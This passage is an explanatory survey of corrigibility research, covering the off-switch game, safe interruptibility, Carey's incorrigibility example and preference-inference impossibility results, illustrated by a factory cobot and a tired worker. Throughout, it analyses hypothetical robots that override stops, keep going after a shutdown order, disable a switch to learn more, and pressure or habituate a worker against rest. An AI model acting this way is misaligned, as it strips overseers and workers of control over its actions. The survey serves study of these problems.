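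Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's behaviour, not as part of the world it should learn about. They call a learning method safely interruptible if the robot eventually learns to do what would be best without any interruptions.

Some ordinary learning methods already have this property. Q-learning estimates the value of an action from its immediate reward plus the value of the best action available next. Sarsa, a closely related method, uses the value of the action the robot actually takes next. For example, a cobot presents a housing, and its best next action, handing over a part, is worth 10. The worker stops it instead, and standing still is worth 0. Q-learning credits presenting the housing with the 10 that could have followed, so the stop does not count against that action. Sarsa credits it with 0, and the robot gradually learns to avoid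 whatever tends to come before a stop. Orseau and Armstrong show how to modify Sarsa to remove this effect. Their proofs concern what happens after unlimited experience, and the robot must still get enough uninterrupted practice to learn the task.

This would be an improvement at the gearbox bench, because a robot that disregarded interruptions in this way would not learn to avoid a worker who often presses the button, or to work where the button is hard to reach. But the robot would also return to the same pace after every restart, because the method is designed to keep stops from changing what it learns. That makes sense in the warehouse, where rain doesn't affect which job matters more. At the bench, a press may be the best evidence the robot gets that the pace is too fast or that the worker's wrist hurts.

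So a designer needs the robot to learn from stops what the worker wants, without learning how to reduce the number of stops. The difference is hard to see from the robot's behaviour. One robot might slow down because it has inferred that the worker prefers a gentler pace, and another because slower work has led to fewer button presses. They would behave alike until the second found that it could also prevent presses by talking the worker out of them. The first would have no reason to do this, provided it was still uncertain about what the worker wanted and treated each stop as information.

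## When would a robot that is learning human preferences let itself be stopped?

A robot that is unsure what a worker wants can gain from letting the worker stop it, because the stop may prevent a harm the robot did not foresee. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expressed this idea in a simple mathematical model, the off-switch game, and proved that it always holds if the person never makes a mistake, but only sometimes if the person can. A robot that is confident in its plan and expects the worker to be wrong fairly often will override the worker, even if its only goal is to serve them.

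### Three moves

The game has two players, a robot and a person. The robot has one action in mind, such as presenting the next housing, and the action is worth U to the person. The person knows U, while the robot has only a probability for each value it might take. The robot moves first and has three choices:

- It can act at once without consulting the person, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
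- It can propose the action and wait. The person then allows the action, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

As in any assistance game, the robot and the person receive the same payoff. Choosing to wait is called deference, because the robot lets the person decide and acts on the answer.

Suppose that the person is perfectly rational and allows the action exactly when U is at least 0. By waiting, the robot keeps every good outcome and replaces every bad one with 0. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two moves is:

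Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Here E stands for the average over everything the robot considers possible. Δ is never negative. If the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, Δ is above zero and waiting is better than any other move. This result, the game's first theorem, applies even to a robot that is 99 per cent sure of its plan, although such a robot may gain very little by waiting.

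The proof resembles a standard result in decision theory, that free information never makes a decision worse on average. But the press has to carry information. If the human pressed the switch at random, waiting would produce a mixture of U and 0, and the robot could do at least as well by choosing the better one itself. Utility indifference, the compensation scheme that Soares and colleagues examined, leaves a robot neutral about its switch at best, whereas in the off-switch game the robot has a positive reason to keep the switch working.

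### People who press by mistake

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then consider a noisily rational person, who sometimes stops a good action or allows a bad one. They assume that the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and write π for the probability that the person allows an action of a given value. The advantage of waiting becomes:

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

The first product is what the robot gains from the person's knowledge. In it, σ² measures how unsure the robot is. The slope of π, written π′, is how much more readily the person allows an action when it is slightly more valuable. Its average, E[π′], measures how closely the person's choices follow the action's value.

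The second product is what the robot would lose by waiting if the person's corrections were random. Here |μ| is the absolute value of μ, the robot's best estimate of U. C is a correction, in which the person overrules what the robot would have done by itself. When μ is positive, the person corrects the robot by pressing the off switch.

When μ and σ both equal 1 and the person is rational, π jumps from 0 to 1 at U = 0, so E[π′] is the height of the bell curve at that point, 0.242. The person corrects the robot whenever U is below zero, which has probability 0.159. The formula therefore gives Δ = 0.242 − 0.159 = 0.083, so the robot waits.

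If the noise parameter β is 1, the person would wrongly block an action worth 1 about 27 per cent of the time. The first product falls to 0.178, the chance of a correction rises to 0.303, and Δ drops to −0.125, so the robot acts without asking. But if σ is 2 instead of 1, Δ rises to about 0.21 with the same person, and the robot waits again.

An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but a designer who made the robot as unsure as possible would find that it got little done. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Uncertainty beyond that point made it readier to wait but less helpful, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from.

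### The limit at the gearbox bench

For the gearbox worker, two possible cases are enough to show the effect. Suppose carrying on is worth +10 with probability 0.9, and −20, because of an injury or a fault, with probability 0.1. On average it is worth 9 − 2 = 7. Suppose also that the worker makes the wrong decision with probability ε in either case. Then deferring is worth:

0.9 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.1 × 20 × ε = 9 − 11ε

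This is more than 7 only if ε is below 2/11, or about 0.18. The robot will therefore defer if it expects the worker to be wrong one time in ten, but not if it expects one time in five. In general, the limit on ε is the expected loss from the bad case divided by the sum of the expected gain and loss.

| Bad case | Carrying on is worth | Deferring is worth | The robot defers if ε is below |
|---|---|---|---|
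| −20, probability 0.1 | 7 | 9 − 11ε | 0.18 |
| −20, probability 0.02 | 9.4 | 9.8 − 10.2ε | 0.04 |
| −200, probability 0.02 | 5.8 | 9.8 − 13.8ε | 0.29 |

In the second row, the robot is surer that nothing is wrong, so it tolerates far fewer errors. It no longer lets itself be stopped by a worker who makes the right decision 95 times in 100. The third row keeps the low probability but treats the bad case as ten times worse, as a designer might for a lasting injury, and the limit rises to 0.29. Whether the robot lets itself be stopped therefore depends heavily on numbers that someone has to choose.

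It also matters which mistakes the worker makes. Let ε₁ be the chance that the worker stops when all is well, and ε₂ the chance that they carry on when something is wrong. With the first row's figures, the robot defers if:

9ε₁ + 2ε₂ < 2

A worker who misses half of all real problems but never stops needlessly scores 1, so the robot defers. It overrides a worker who catches every problem but stops needlessly a quarter of the time, because that worker scores 2.25. The calculation is correct given its assumptions, but in practice a confident robot defers least to the most cautious workers.

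### A toddler in a self-driving car

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a robot should sometimes override a person, and give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no one else in the car. They think it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. The car has little doubt that it should drive safely to school, and the child would not understand a fault in its driving, let alone respond sensibly to one. They add that the argument clearly would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, because it depends on the child's limited reasoning.

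However, their formula uses only the link between a person's choices and the value of the action, not the person's age or reasoning, so the robot would treat an adult with a high enough estimated error rate the same way as the toddler. An adult who is exhausted or confused may choose badly for an hour.

The example still transfers poorly to the gearbox bench. The toddler has almost no information about the drive that the car lacks, whereas the worker knows how their own wrist feels and probably knows gearboxes better than the robot does. There is also ample evidence that toddlers make poor traffic decisions, while a worker's ε may be only a default setting, and it is doubtful that a robot could learn it by watching. Finally, a parent has already decided that the toddler is going to preschool, but a competent adult has no such guardian. The example justifies keeping a switch away from someone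 who cannot use it sensibly, but it gives no reason to treat a tired adult as that kind of person.

### When the robot's model is wrong

Both theorems take the robot's starting probabilities as given. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed how badly things can go if the robot's model of the person is wrong. (CIRL is short for the assistance game's original name.)

In his example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on the person's preferences. A programmer's sign error makes one robot in ten value the −50 outcome at +54. A robot with this error takes the risky action whatever the person recommends and however much it learns about the person's preferences, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. The person therefore loses 50 in 5 per cent of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game, which is more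 than the gains from the other games can make up.

Letting the person order a shutdown does not help, because the faulty robot compares 54 with 0 and keeps going. If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey the order, the person can earn an average of 0.9, but the losses return if the robot finds a way to avoid the situation where the order works. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even when the rest of the software is wrong. A cobot's separate safety controller does much the same for its arm.

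More experience may not correct the error, because the robot interprets everything it sees through the same faulty model. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, similarly concludes that a robot that receives orders can go on making mistakes indefinitely if its model omits something the person cares about.

Carey's numbers are invented, so they show what could happen but not how often. At the gearbox bench, a much smaller error is enough to make the robot override when it should defer. Suppose the true probability of the bad case is 0.1, the robot assumes 0.02, and the worker errs one time in ten. The robot sets its limit on the worker's error rate at 0.04, so it overrides. The correct limit was 0.18, and deferring would have been worth 7.9, compared with 7 for overriding. No designer can list every reason a person might have for stopping,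 so errors of this size are much more likely than a reversed sign.

Carey also describes an error that a test of the model would miss. Suppose a robot follows orders for a trial period, then acts on its own only if its model predicted those orders well. If the software records two different actions under one label, its predictions will look perfect. A cobot that recorded "stepped back to fetch a part" and "stepped back because of pain" as the same event could pass such a test and then respond to both by presenting another housing.

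### What the robot knows and the worker doesn't

In the off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that a robot can have reason to act without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational.

They give the example of an AI assistant that helps someone delete files. The person's computer runs either an old or a new operating system, and only the person knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one of the two, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

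| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best to refuse on the old system and accept on the new one, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old-system code without asking, since the worst result is a harmless failure, and asks only about new-system code. In this best plan, the assistant bypasses the person half the time, even though neither has made a mistake and both want the same thing.

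Garber and colleagues prove that deference is always safe when the person knows everything the robot knows. If the robot knows everything the person knows, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, changes that look like improvements can make the robot defer less. In an example with three operating systems, the robot asked a person less often when they could see their system's exact version number than when they could see only its first digit. In another example, the robot went from always asking to almost never asking when it was allowed to send one extra message.

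At the bench, both sides have private information. The worker feels the pain, and the cobot may have a force reading that suggests a badly seated gear. Garber and colleagues show that a robot that can communicate everything it has observed can always leave the decision to the person. This is a good reason for the cobot to report the reading and then wait. A cobot limited to stock phrases such as "twelve units left" could not communicate everything it has observed, so it would not meet the condition for this result.

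The results are for a single decision in which asking questions carries no penalty, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often such examples arise in practice. They also point out that the payoffs may not capture everything a person cares about. A worker may want to be asked even when asking doesn't improve the outcome, in which case the extra 0.75 overstates the benefit of bypassing them.

In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt list four conditions that together guarantee a robot in an assistance game will shut down when it is sure an attentive person would ask it to. Two of these are that the robot knows what the person has observed and that the person never requests a shutdown unnecessarily. Neither is realistic when a worker has a sore wrist that no sensor can detect.

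### Answers the robot may misread

A robot may misunderstand even a worker who is always right. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an AI assistant, Rob, that can book an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. Rob believes the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Rob asks first and follows her answer, and the answer is perfectly reliable, the average rises to 40.5. If the answer misleads Rob more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, because of a bad connection, a lie or self-deception, booking without asking is better on average.

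This is the gearbox calculation with different numbers. Alice's expected loss is 0.5 and her expected gain is 40.5, and 0.5/41 is about 0.012. In the gearbox case, ε was the worker's mistake, but in Neth's example it can be the robot's failure to understand the person. A robot that considers only the total error cannot distinguish between these and may treat its own misunderstanding as the person's mistake.

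Suppose the worker makes the wrong decision 5 per cent of the time, and the robot misreads 15 per cent of what the worker does. The combined error rate is then 18.5 per cent, just over the first limit of 18.2 per cent. So the robot overrides the worker, mostly because of its own perception errors. The obvious remedy is to improve the robot's perception or have it ask a clearer question.

Neth also separates deferring, which requires the robot to act on the human's answer, from learning, which leaves it free to choose what to do afterwards. Because of that freedom, listening never makes the robot worse off by its own estimate. With an error rate of 2 per cent, Rob would listen to Alice's view and then book the hotel whatever she said. Similarly, a cobot that listens without deferring might ask "Do you want to stop here?", hear "yes", and urge the worker to continue.

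The theorem about free information assumes that the robot maximises expected value and is certain that it will revise its probabilities correctly. Neth notes that exact revision is often too hard to compute, and that designers may prefer robots that give extra weight to the worst case. A robot that departs from either assumption can have reason to refuse free information. This matters less at the workbench than misreading the worker does, since a cobot watches the worker anyway.

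One reply is that Rob is right to act when it has good reason to distrust the answer. Neth accepts this if Rob's starting probabilities are reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because it seemed to spare designers from having to specify correctly what people want. If deference depends on the robot's starting probabilities about what people want, designers still have much the same job. This seems right, and it is a more serious problem than the 1.2 per cent figure, which Neth got by making Rob very confident.

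### Costly questions and options that don't compare

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) tests the original result with a robot that has to learn a person's preferences from a series of choices they make between pairs of options. The robot then acts, does nothing or defers to the person. If the person's choices contain errors and the robot is certain about what the person wants, deferring is never the best move.

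Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 error-prone choices. A robot that kept a single best estimate never deferred. Robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes deferred, and the three methods of approximating that uncertainty gave similar results. They therefore warn against learning people's preferences with models that give one answer and no measure of uncertainty, such as ordinary neural networks.

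A robot also defers less when each question carries a penalty, such as lost time or irritation. Benavoli and colleagues show that, with such a penalty, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a rational person. In the bench example, a penalty of 1 per question reduces the value of deferring to 8 − 11ε and lowers the limit on ε from 0.18 to 0.09. With a penalty of 2, the robot never asks. An employer that logs the robot's questions as downtime therefore gives it a reason to stop asking.

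In a later paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) question whether people's inconsistent choices are errors. Someone may care about two things and have no fixed rate of exchange between them. Suppose the gearbox worker values both the bonus for a finished batch and an evening without a sore wrist. They may be unable to say whether finishing or resting is better overall, but they have to do one or the other, so they finish on Tuesday and rest on Thursday.

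A robot that assumes a single scale of value will interpret this as noise and raise its estimate of β. The worker has made no mistake on either day, but the robot now has more reason to override them. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people answer that they cannot choose between two options, and having the robot learn several scales of value instead of one. This would help with questionnaires but less with a pause, because a worker must either stop or continue, and the robot sees only that action.

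### When the worker gives no command

In the off-switch game, the human answers yes or no to a particular proposal. A worker who withdraws may not be responding to any proposal, but much of the arithmetic still applies. Acting and deferring lead to different results only when the worker stops, so the robot can make the same comparison after the worker has stepped back. If ε is 0.1, the withdrawal raises the probability of the bad case from 0.1 to 0.5, and carrying on is worth −5. If ε is 0.25, the probability rises only to 0.25, and carrying on is worth 2.5. The limit on ε is still 0.18.

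However, the robot cannot seat the gears itself, so its only alternative to deferring is to urge the worker to continue. Suppose urging would persuade 60 per cent of workers who stopped by mistake, but only 30 per cent of those who stopped for a good reason. The limit then falls to 0.10, so the robot starts urging at a lower error rate than before. In effect, it relies on injured workers to refuse, and the calculation leaves out the burden that refusing places on them.

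Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another gap, which is that in their game the person's press of the off switch is the robot's only source of information about what the person wants. If there are other sources, a robot may have reason to disable the switch, learn more and then decide. A cobot could similarly keep a worker going for another two housings to see whether they really are in pain.

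Misreading is probably the most serious objection to the off-switch game for withdrawals, because stepping back is a much less clear signal than pressing a button. A model that leaves out possible explanations is nearly as damaging, since the robot has to work out the reason for the pause itself. Private information and incomparable options matter for both commands and withdrawals. Carey's concern about robots that avoid the shutdown order applies only to commands.

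The most promising remedy has the same restriction. Benavoli and colleagues propose giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority, so that no number of finished gearboxes could outweigh it. An ordinary reward function cannot express this, because enough of one good can always make up for the loss of another. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) contains a related proof that no single numerical reward can meet all five of its criteria for a robot that accepts correction, across the situations the paper considers.

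If the worker's instructions had absolute priority, the robot would obey a stop command however mistaken it judged the worker to be, so ε would be irrelevant. But a worker who steps back has not given an instruction. If the robot has to judge whether stepping back counts as one, its response again depends on its estimates of the worker. A designer can avoid this only by deciding in advance that stepping back counts as an instruction not to pressure the worker.

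## Can behaviour alone show that a pause is irrational?

In the off-switch game, a robot's choice between deferring and overriding depends on how often it expects the worker to be wrong. The robot cannot learn this error rate from behaviour alone, because to count a pause as an error it has to know what the worker wanted, and it is trying to learn that from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot determine both what a person wants and how often they are wrong. They also argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't help.

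### Three workers who pause alike

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair, made up of a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is the process, with its biases, that turns the reward function into behaviour:

behaviour = p(R)

Here "behaviour" means what the person would do in every possible situation, which is far more than any robot will see.

Suppose the gearbox worker always carries on at two o'clock and always stops at four. At least three pairs fit this behaviour. In the table, the numbers are the value to the worker of carrying on, with stopping worth 0.

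| Worker | Carrying on at two | Carrying on at four | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | +4 | −5 | Picks the better option |
| Biased | +12 | +12 | Picks the better option, but takes 15 off the value of work when tired |
| Contrary | −4 | +5 | Picks the worse option |

The rational worker values rest once their wrist is sore. The biased worker wants the batch finished, but by four o'clock tiredness makes a benefit of 12 from continuing look like a loss of 3. The contrary worker reliably does the opposite of what they value. All three carry on at two and stop at four, but a robot serving each worker's reward function should treat them differently. It should leave the rational worker alone, urge the biased worker to continue at four, and urge the contrary worker to rest at two and work at four.

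This is an instance of a general theorem that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. One planner that proves this ignores the reward function and always outputs the behaviour. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

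Watching for longer would help if the robot knew the worker was rational. Two reward functions that lead to the same choice at one bench may lead to different choices at another, so the robot could try to distinguish them by varying the conditions. It could also test for a particular bias. Suppose the robot offers at noon to book a stop for four o'clock. The biased worker, who isn't tired yet, should decline, so a worker who accepts doesn't have exactly that bias. But they may still value finishing and overestimate at noon how tired they will be. The robot can rule out any one combination of values and bias, but another will always fit the worker's behaviour.

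The contrary worker doesn't even need a new version. If −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, then reversing both signs changes nothing:

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

The same is true of a noisily rational worker. The probability of each choice depends on its value divided by β, and that ratio stays the same if both change sign. The rational and contrary workers therefore behave identically in every situation the robot could arrange. The theorem holds even if the robot knows exactly what the worker would do, so more observation would not help.

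### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Scientists usually follow Occam's razor, which favours simpler explanations over contrived ones. A planner that always picks the worse option looks contrived. To test whether simplicity would rule it out, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair of planner and reward function by its description length, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

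Any pair that fits the worker contains the worker's behaviour, because a program only has to apply the planner to the reward function to produce it. So no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Given that program, a few more lines are enough to build pairs that fit perfectly and explain nothing:

- The worker wants nothing, and the planner outputs the behaviour anyway.
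- The worker wants only to do whatever they in fact do. Each such action earns 1, any other earns 0, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The worker gets −1 for whatever they in fact do and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

These degenerate pairs are about as short as any pair can be, but they would guide a cobot poorly. If the robot assumes the worker wants nothing, it has no reason to prefer one action to another. If it assumes the worker wants whatever they do, it will never object to a pause, but it will also never recognise a lapse. If it assumes the worker dislikes whatever they do, it will treat every finished gearbox as a mistake.

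A sensible pair also has a mirror image that takes barely any more code to describe. A programmer can turn "pick the largest" into "pick the smallest" by changing one word, and can reverse the reward function with a minus sign. The usual way of turning length into probability halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit, so a mirror image ten bits longer would be about a thousand times less likely. But those ten bits may reflect the choice of notation more than anything about the worker. Many engineers describe goals as penalties to minimise, and the mirror image could be the shorter of the two in a language designed for that.

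The remaining step is to show that the sensible pair is longer than the degenerate ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture. A sensible pair has to record how strong each bias is. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures, and sometimes change their own answers. A sensible pair therefore contains information about both the worker and whoever judges what is rational.

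This step is less secure than the others. A complicated explanation can still be the shortest one for complicated behaviour, and nobody knows the shortest program for a human being. A single law that lists every event would also "explain" the history of the universe, and physicists don't distrust simple laws because of that. But physicists can often accept two descriptions that predict the same events, whereas whether a robot should urge a worker on depends on which description is right. Even if the sensible pair is the simplest of all, its mirror image is nearly as simple.

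The result also depends on the programming language. Description lengths in two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Someone who already knew the correct pair could design a language that describes it with the single character 0. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to languages in which operations such as applying a planner or reversing a sign are short to write, as they are in ordinary languages.

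Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Counting a program's running time doesn't solve the problem. Neither does limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function, since each degenerate pair makes one of them trivial. Requiring the two to be equally complex excludes these three pairs, but not mixtures that use one pair in some situations and another pair in others.

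A robot can still predict the worker, because every one of these pairs gives the right predictions. The result also doesn't imply that people have no preferences, and Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, rejects any reading of it as radical scepticism. People judge each other's mistakes all the time and often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, they must be relying on something besides the behaviour they observe.

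### Putting the missing assumptions in

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing piece a normative assumption, an assumption about the planner or the reward function that nobody can deduce from observations alone. One such assumption, that workers don't reliably act against their own values, rules out the contrary worker. Another, that stopping because of pain is not a mistake, matters much more at the gearbox bench.

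How many of these a designer would need is an open question. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples of biases and preferences give the system a rough idea of what a preference is, and it can learn the rest from psychology papers, encyclopedias and fiction. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. He argues that the effect of irrelevant numbers on what people will pay is formally very close to a taste and quite unlike racial bias or hindsight bias. A system taught with a handful of labels would then make mistakes in cases the labels didn't cover, and making it more intelligent wouldn't help.

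Current language models were trained on most of that literature, so they will probably give a plausible account of why a worker might stop. This gives some support to the optimistic scenario. But a model that describes pauses sensibly in general may still misclassify a particular worker's pause, and its account will include the assumptions in its training texts about work and idleness.

Looking inside the person might also help. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has very strong cards, but Bob has been betting as if his were stronger, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have inferred from his confidence that he will probably win. These opposite motives produce the same call. Someone who could read Alice's decision procedure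 could see whether it relied on the cards or on Bob's manner, but only by assuming that the parts of the procedure mean what they seem to mean. Similarly, a sensor on the worker's wrist might show that it is strained, but a person would still have to tell the robot that a strained wrist is a good reason to stop.

Another appendix concerns a robot that changes what the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann call this "overriding" the person's reward function, which is broader than acting against a stop. If a worker resumes after the robot urges them to, they may be rational throughout and value carrying on when urged, or they may still value rest and the urging has bypassed their judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann propose calling an action an override if it puts the person in a situation where their own behaviour serves their reward function badly. Applying this definition requires knowing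 the reward function, so it cannot help a robot that is still trying to learn that function.

Their formalism also shows why such a robot might override people deliberately. Suppose that leaving the worker alone is worth 10. The robot could instead press the worker into a habit of skipping breaks, which would lower that to 9. But it gives a 2 per cent probability to the idea that a worker with this habit truly values it, in which case the habit is worth 100. The expected value of pressing is then:

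0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 9 = 10.82

The robot presses because it can choose a habit that would be very easy to satisfy if the unlikely idea were true. If the worker is less than fully rational, the robot can gain even without this trick, by taking over and correcting the worker's choices. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism doesn't yet capture self-determination, which is what a worker would object to losing.

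### The principle of charity

The philosopher Donald Davidson dealt with a similar problem in language. Someone interpreting an unfamiliar language can observe which sentences a speaker accepts, but acceptance depends on both what the sentence means and what the speaker believes. If the speaker accepts a sentence on a dry day, it may mean "it is dry", or it may mean "it is raining" and the speaker is wrong. Davidson's answer, the principle of charity, was to assume that speakers are largely consistent and largely right by the interpreter's own standards. He thought nobody could interpret anyone without this assumption.

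Davidson's principle of charity rules out the contrary worker, since it makes no sense to credit someone with goals that they unfailingly work against. We can't use it to tell the rational worker from the biased one, because both act sensibly for most of the day. Its application also depends on the interpreter's standards. A production manager who thinks any sensible person would finish the last twelve units will charitably assume that the worker wants to, and so will see the pause as a slip. A designer could instead apply charity to each pause, and have the robot assume that the worker has a good reason until there is evidence against it. That would protect the worker better, but it goes beyond Davidson's principle, which concerns a person's beliefs and actions as a whole.

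Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested something close to charity. They simulated twelve kinds of people moving around small grids with a few rewarding or harmful squares. Some were perfectly rational, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, too cautious or easily tempted by nearby rewards. Half of the twelve also made random errors. The researchers gave a program 8,000 examples and used it to estimate what each simulated person wanted. The table shows the share of the best possible reward that a rational agent would collect by following those estimates, averaged over the twelve kinds.

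| How the program modelled the planner | Share of best possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed it was perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Assumed it was noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learned it from 7,000 examples with known goals | 89.5% |
| Learned it together with the goals, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% |
| Learned it together with the goals, with no such start | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates the impossibility result, because the program had no assumption to separate goals from biases and learned almost nothing useful about the goals. Starting from a rational planner, which is a mechanical form of charitable interpretation, raised the score to 86.4 per cent. Giving the program the goals of some tasks worked slightly better on average.

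To learn the planner, however, the program had to approximate it with a neural network, which made it less accurate when the person was perfectly rational. In that case, an exact planner scored 98.1 per cent, compared with 86.9 per cent for the network trained on known goals. But the exact planner assumed rationality, and its score fell to 8.7 per cent when the person made random errors. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for the foreseeable future, robots will need some built-in knowledge of human biases as well as data.

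This experiment was entirely simulated, and its method would be hard to apply at a real workbench. A factory could run short tests with a bonus for speed and treat the bonus as the known goal. This is a normative assumption, because a worker may care more about doing the job neatly. The method also assumes that people plan the same way across similar tasks, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption. A ten-minute test would reveal little about how someone handles tiredness in the seventh hour of a shift.

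### How wrong can the model be?

If assumptions are unavoidable, a designer needs to know how much damage a slightly wrong one does. Skalse and Abate (2024) give the most complete answer so far in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They examine when a robot that assumes the wrong link between a person's reward function and their behaviour will still learn a good enough reward function from unlimited data.

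If the robot assumes perfect rationality, it tolerates no error in its model of the person. If it uses the noisily rational model, it can still identify the best action, as long as the person takes every option sometimes and the best one most often. Suppose that resting is best for a worker with a sore wrist. If the worker rests on 60 per cent of sore afternoons, the robot learns that resting is better, whatever explains the other 40. If habit or fear of the supervisor keeps the worker going on 60 per cent of them, the robot learns that continuing is better. The model therefore copes with occasional mistakes, but not with a bias that leads the worker to the wrong choice most of the time.

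If the robot must correctly rank every possible way of behaving, and not just find the best one, the noisily rational model can be wrong only about β. The value of β decided whether the robot urged the gearbox worker on because that robot was judging a single pause. Skalse and Abate assume unlimited data, and a wrong β then only rescales every value by the same factor. If a worker carries on 95 per cent of the time, for example, the robot infers that carrying on is worth about 12 when β is 4, and about 24 when β is 8. The ranking stays the same, but the robot may still decide differently if it weighs the batch's inferred value against a penalty for injury that a designer set separately.

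Errors in the discount factor, which sets how much less weight a person gives to later rewards, are more dangerous. So are errors in the model of how actions change the world, such as how fast a sore wrist recovers. Skalse and Abate prove that with even a slight error in either, none of the standard models can guarantee a roughly correct reward function.

Suppose, for example, that the worker multiplies rewards by 0.9 for each step of delay. A gain of 9 now followed by a loss of 10 at the next step is then worth 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. This pair has no effect on behaviour, so the robot cannot tell whether it belongs in the reward function. If the correct factor is 0.95, the pair is worth −0.5. The robot cannot limit the pair's size either, so one a thousand times larger would fit the worker's behaviour equally well and be worth −500.

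These worst-case results don't show that a typical robot will go this badly wrong. Skalse and Abate also prove that tiny errors in the observed behaviour can mislead any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward, but they note that the proof relies on people who are almost indifferent between their options, which may be rare. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that small biases chosen to do harm can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, though, this error grows at most in proportion to the error in the model, so improving the model is worthwhile.

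Biases can help a robot infer what a person wants, if it models them correctly. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a dangerous hole with rewards on either side. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward they prefer, so the robot can't tell their preference from their behaviour. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the robot which one they prefer.

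The most troubling result for the gearbox worker comes from *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), in which Skalse and Abate consider people whose impatience changes as a reward gets closer. Someone like this might plan at noon to work until five, then choose at four to stop. Behavioural research suggests that many people are like this. A robot generally can't identify the best course of action from such people's behaviour, even if its model of them is correct. Yet these are the people who take pauses they later regret, and only that kind of pause could justify urging the worker to continue.

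### Does it help to ask the worker?

Strictly speaking, the theorem still applies if the worker says why they stopped, because it covers everything they would do, including everything they would say. "My wrist hurts" is consistent with an honest worker in pain, a worker who wants an excuse, and a contrary worker who would rather be working. Armstrong likewise argues that one of the simplest explanations of human writing in general is that people are always rational and their statements are mere "speech acts", made for effect like a dishonest politician's promises. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that people's accounts of themselves vary with the order of the questions.

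But to interpret a stated reason, the robot only has to assume that people are mostly honest about pain, while a silent pause requires a full theory of their biases. With β at 4, the worker's pause raised the robot's estimate of the probability of pain to about 51 per cent. Suppose that 90 per cent of workers in pain would say that their wrist hurts, and 5 per cent of workers without pain would say so too. If this worker says so, the estimate rises to about 95 per cent.

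The robot can check only some of the worker's reasons for stopping. If the worker reports a burr in the last housing, somebody can look for it, but there is nothing comparable to inspect when the worker says "I'd rather finish tomorrow", because that statement is about the preference the robot is trying to learn.

Statements can also conflict with actions. A worker might say at nine in the morning, "Keep me going until the batch is done", and then stop at four. Sammy Martin, in a comment on Armstrong's post, suggests comparing what people approve of with what they do and treating the differences as signs of bias, since people often approve of less biased choices than they make. This could reduce the number of assumptions a designer needs. But the worker made the morning request before their wrist hurt, so the decision at four may be the better informed one, and a designer can't tell from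 the request and the stop alone which of them to correct.

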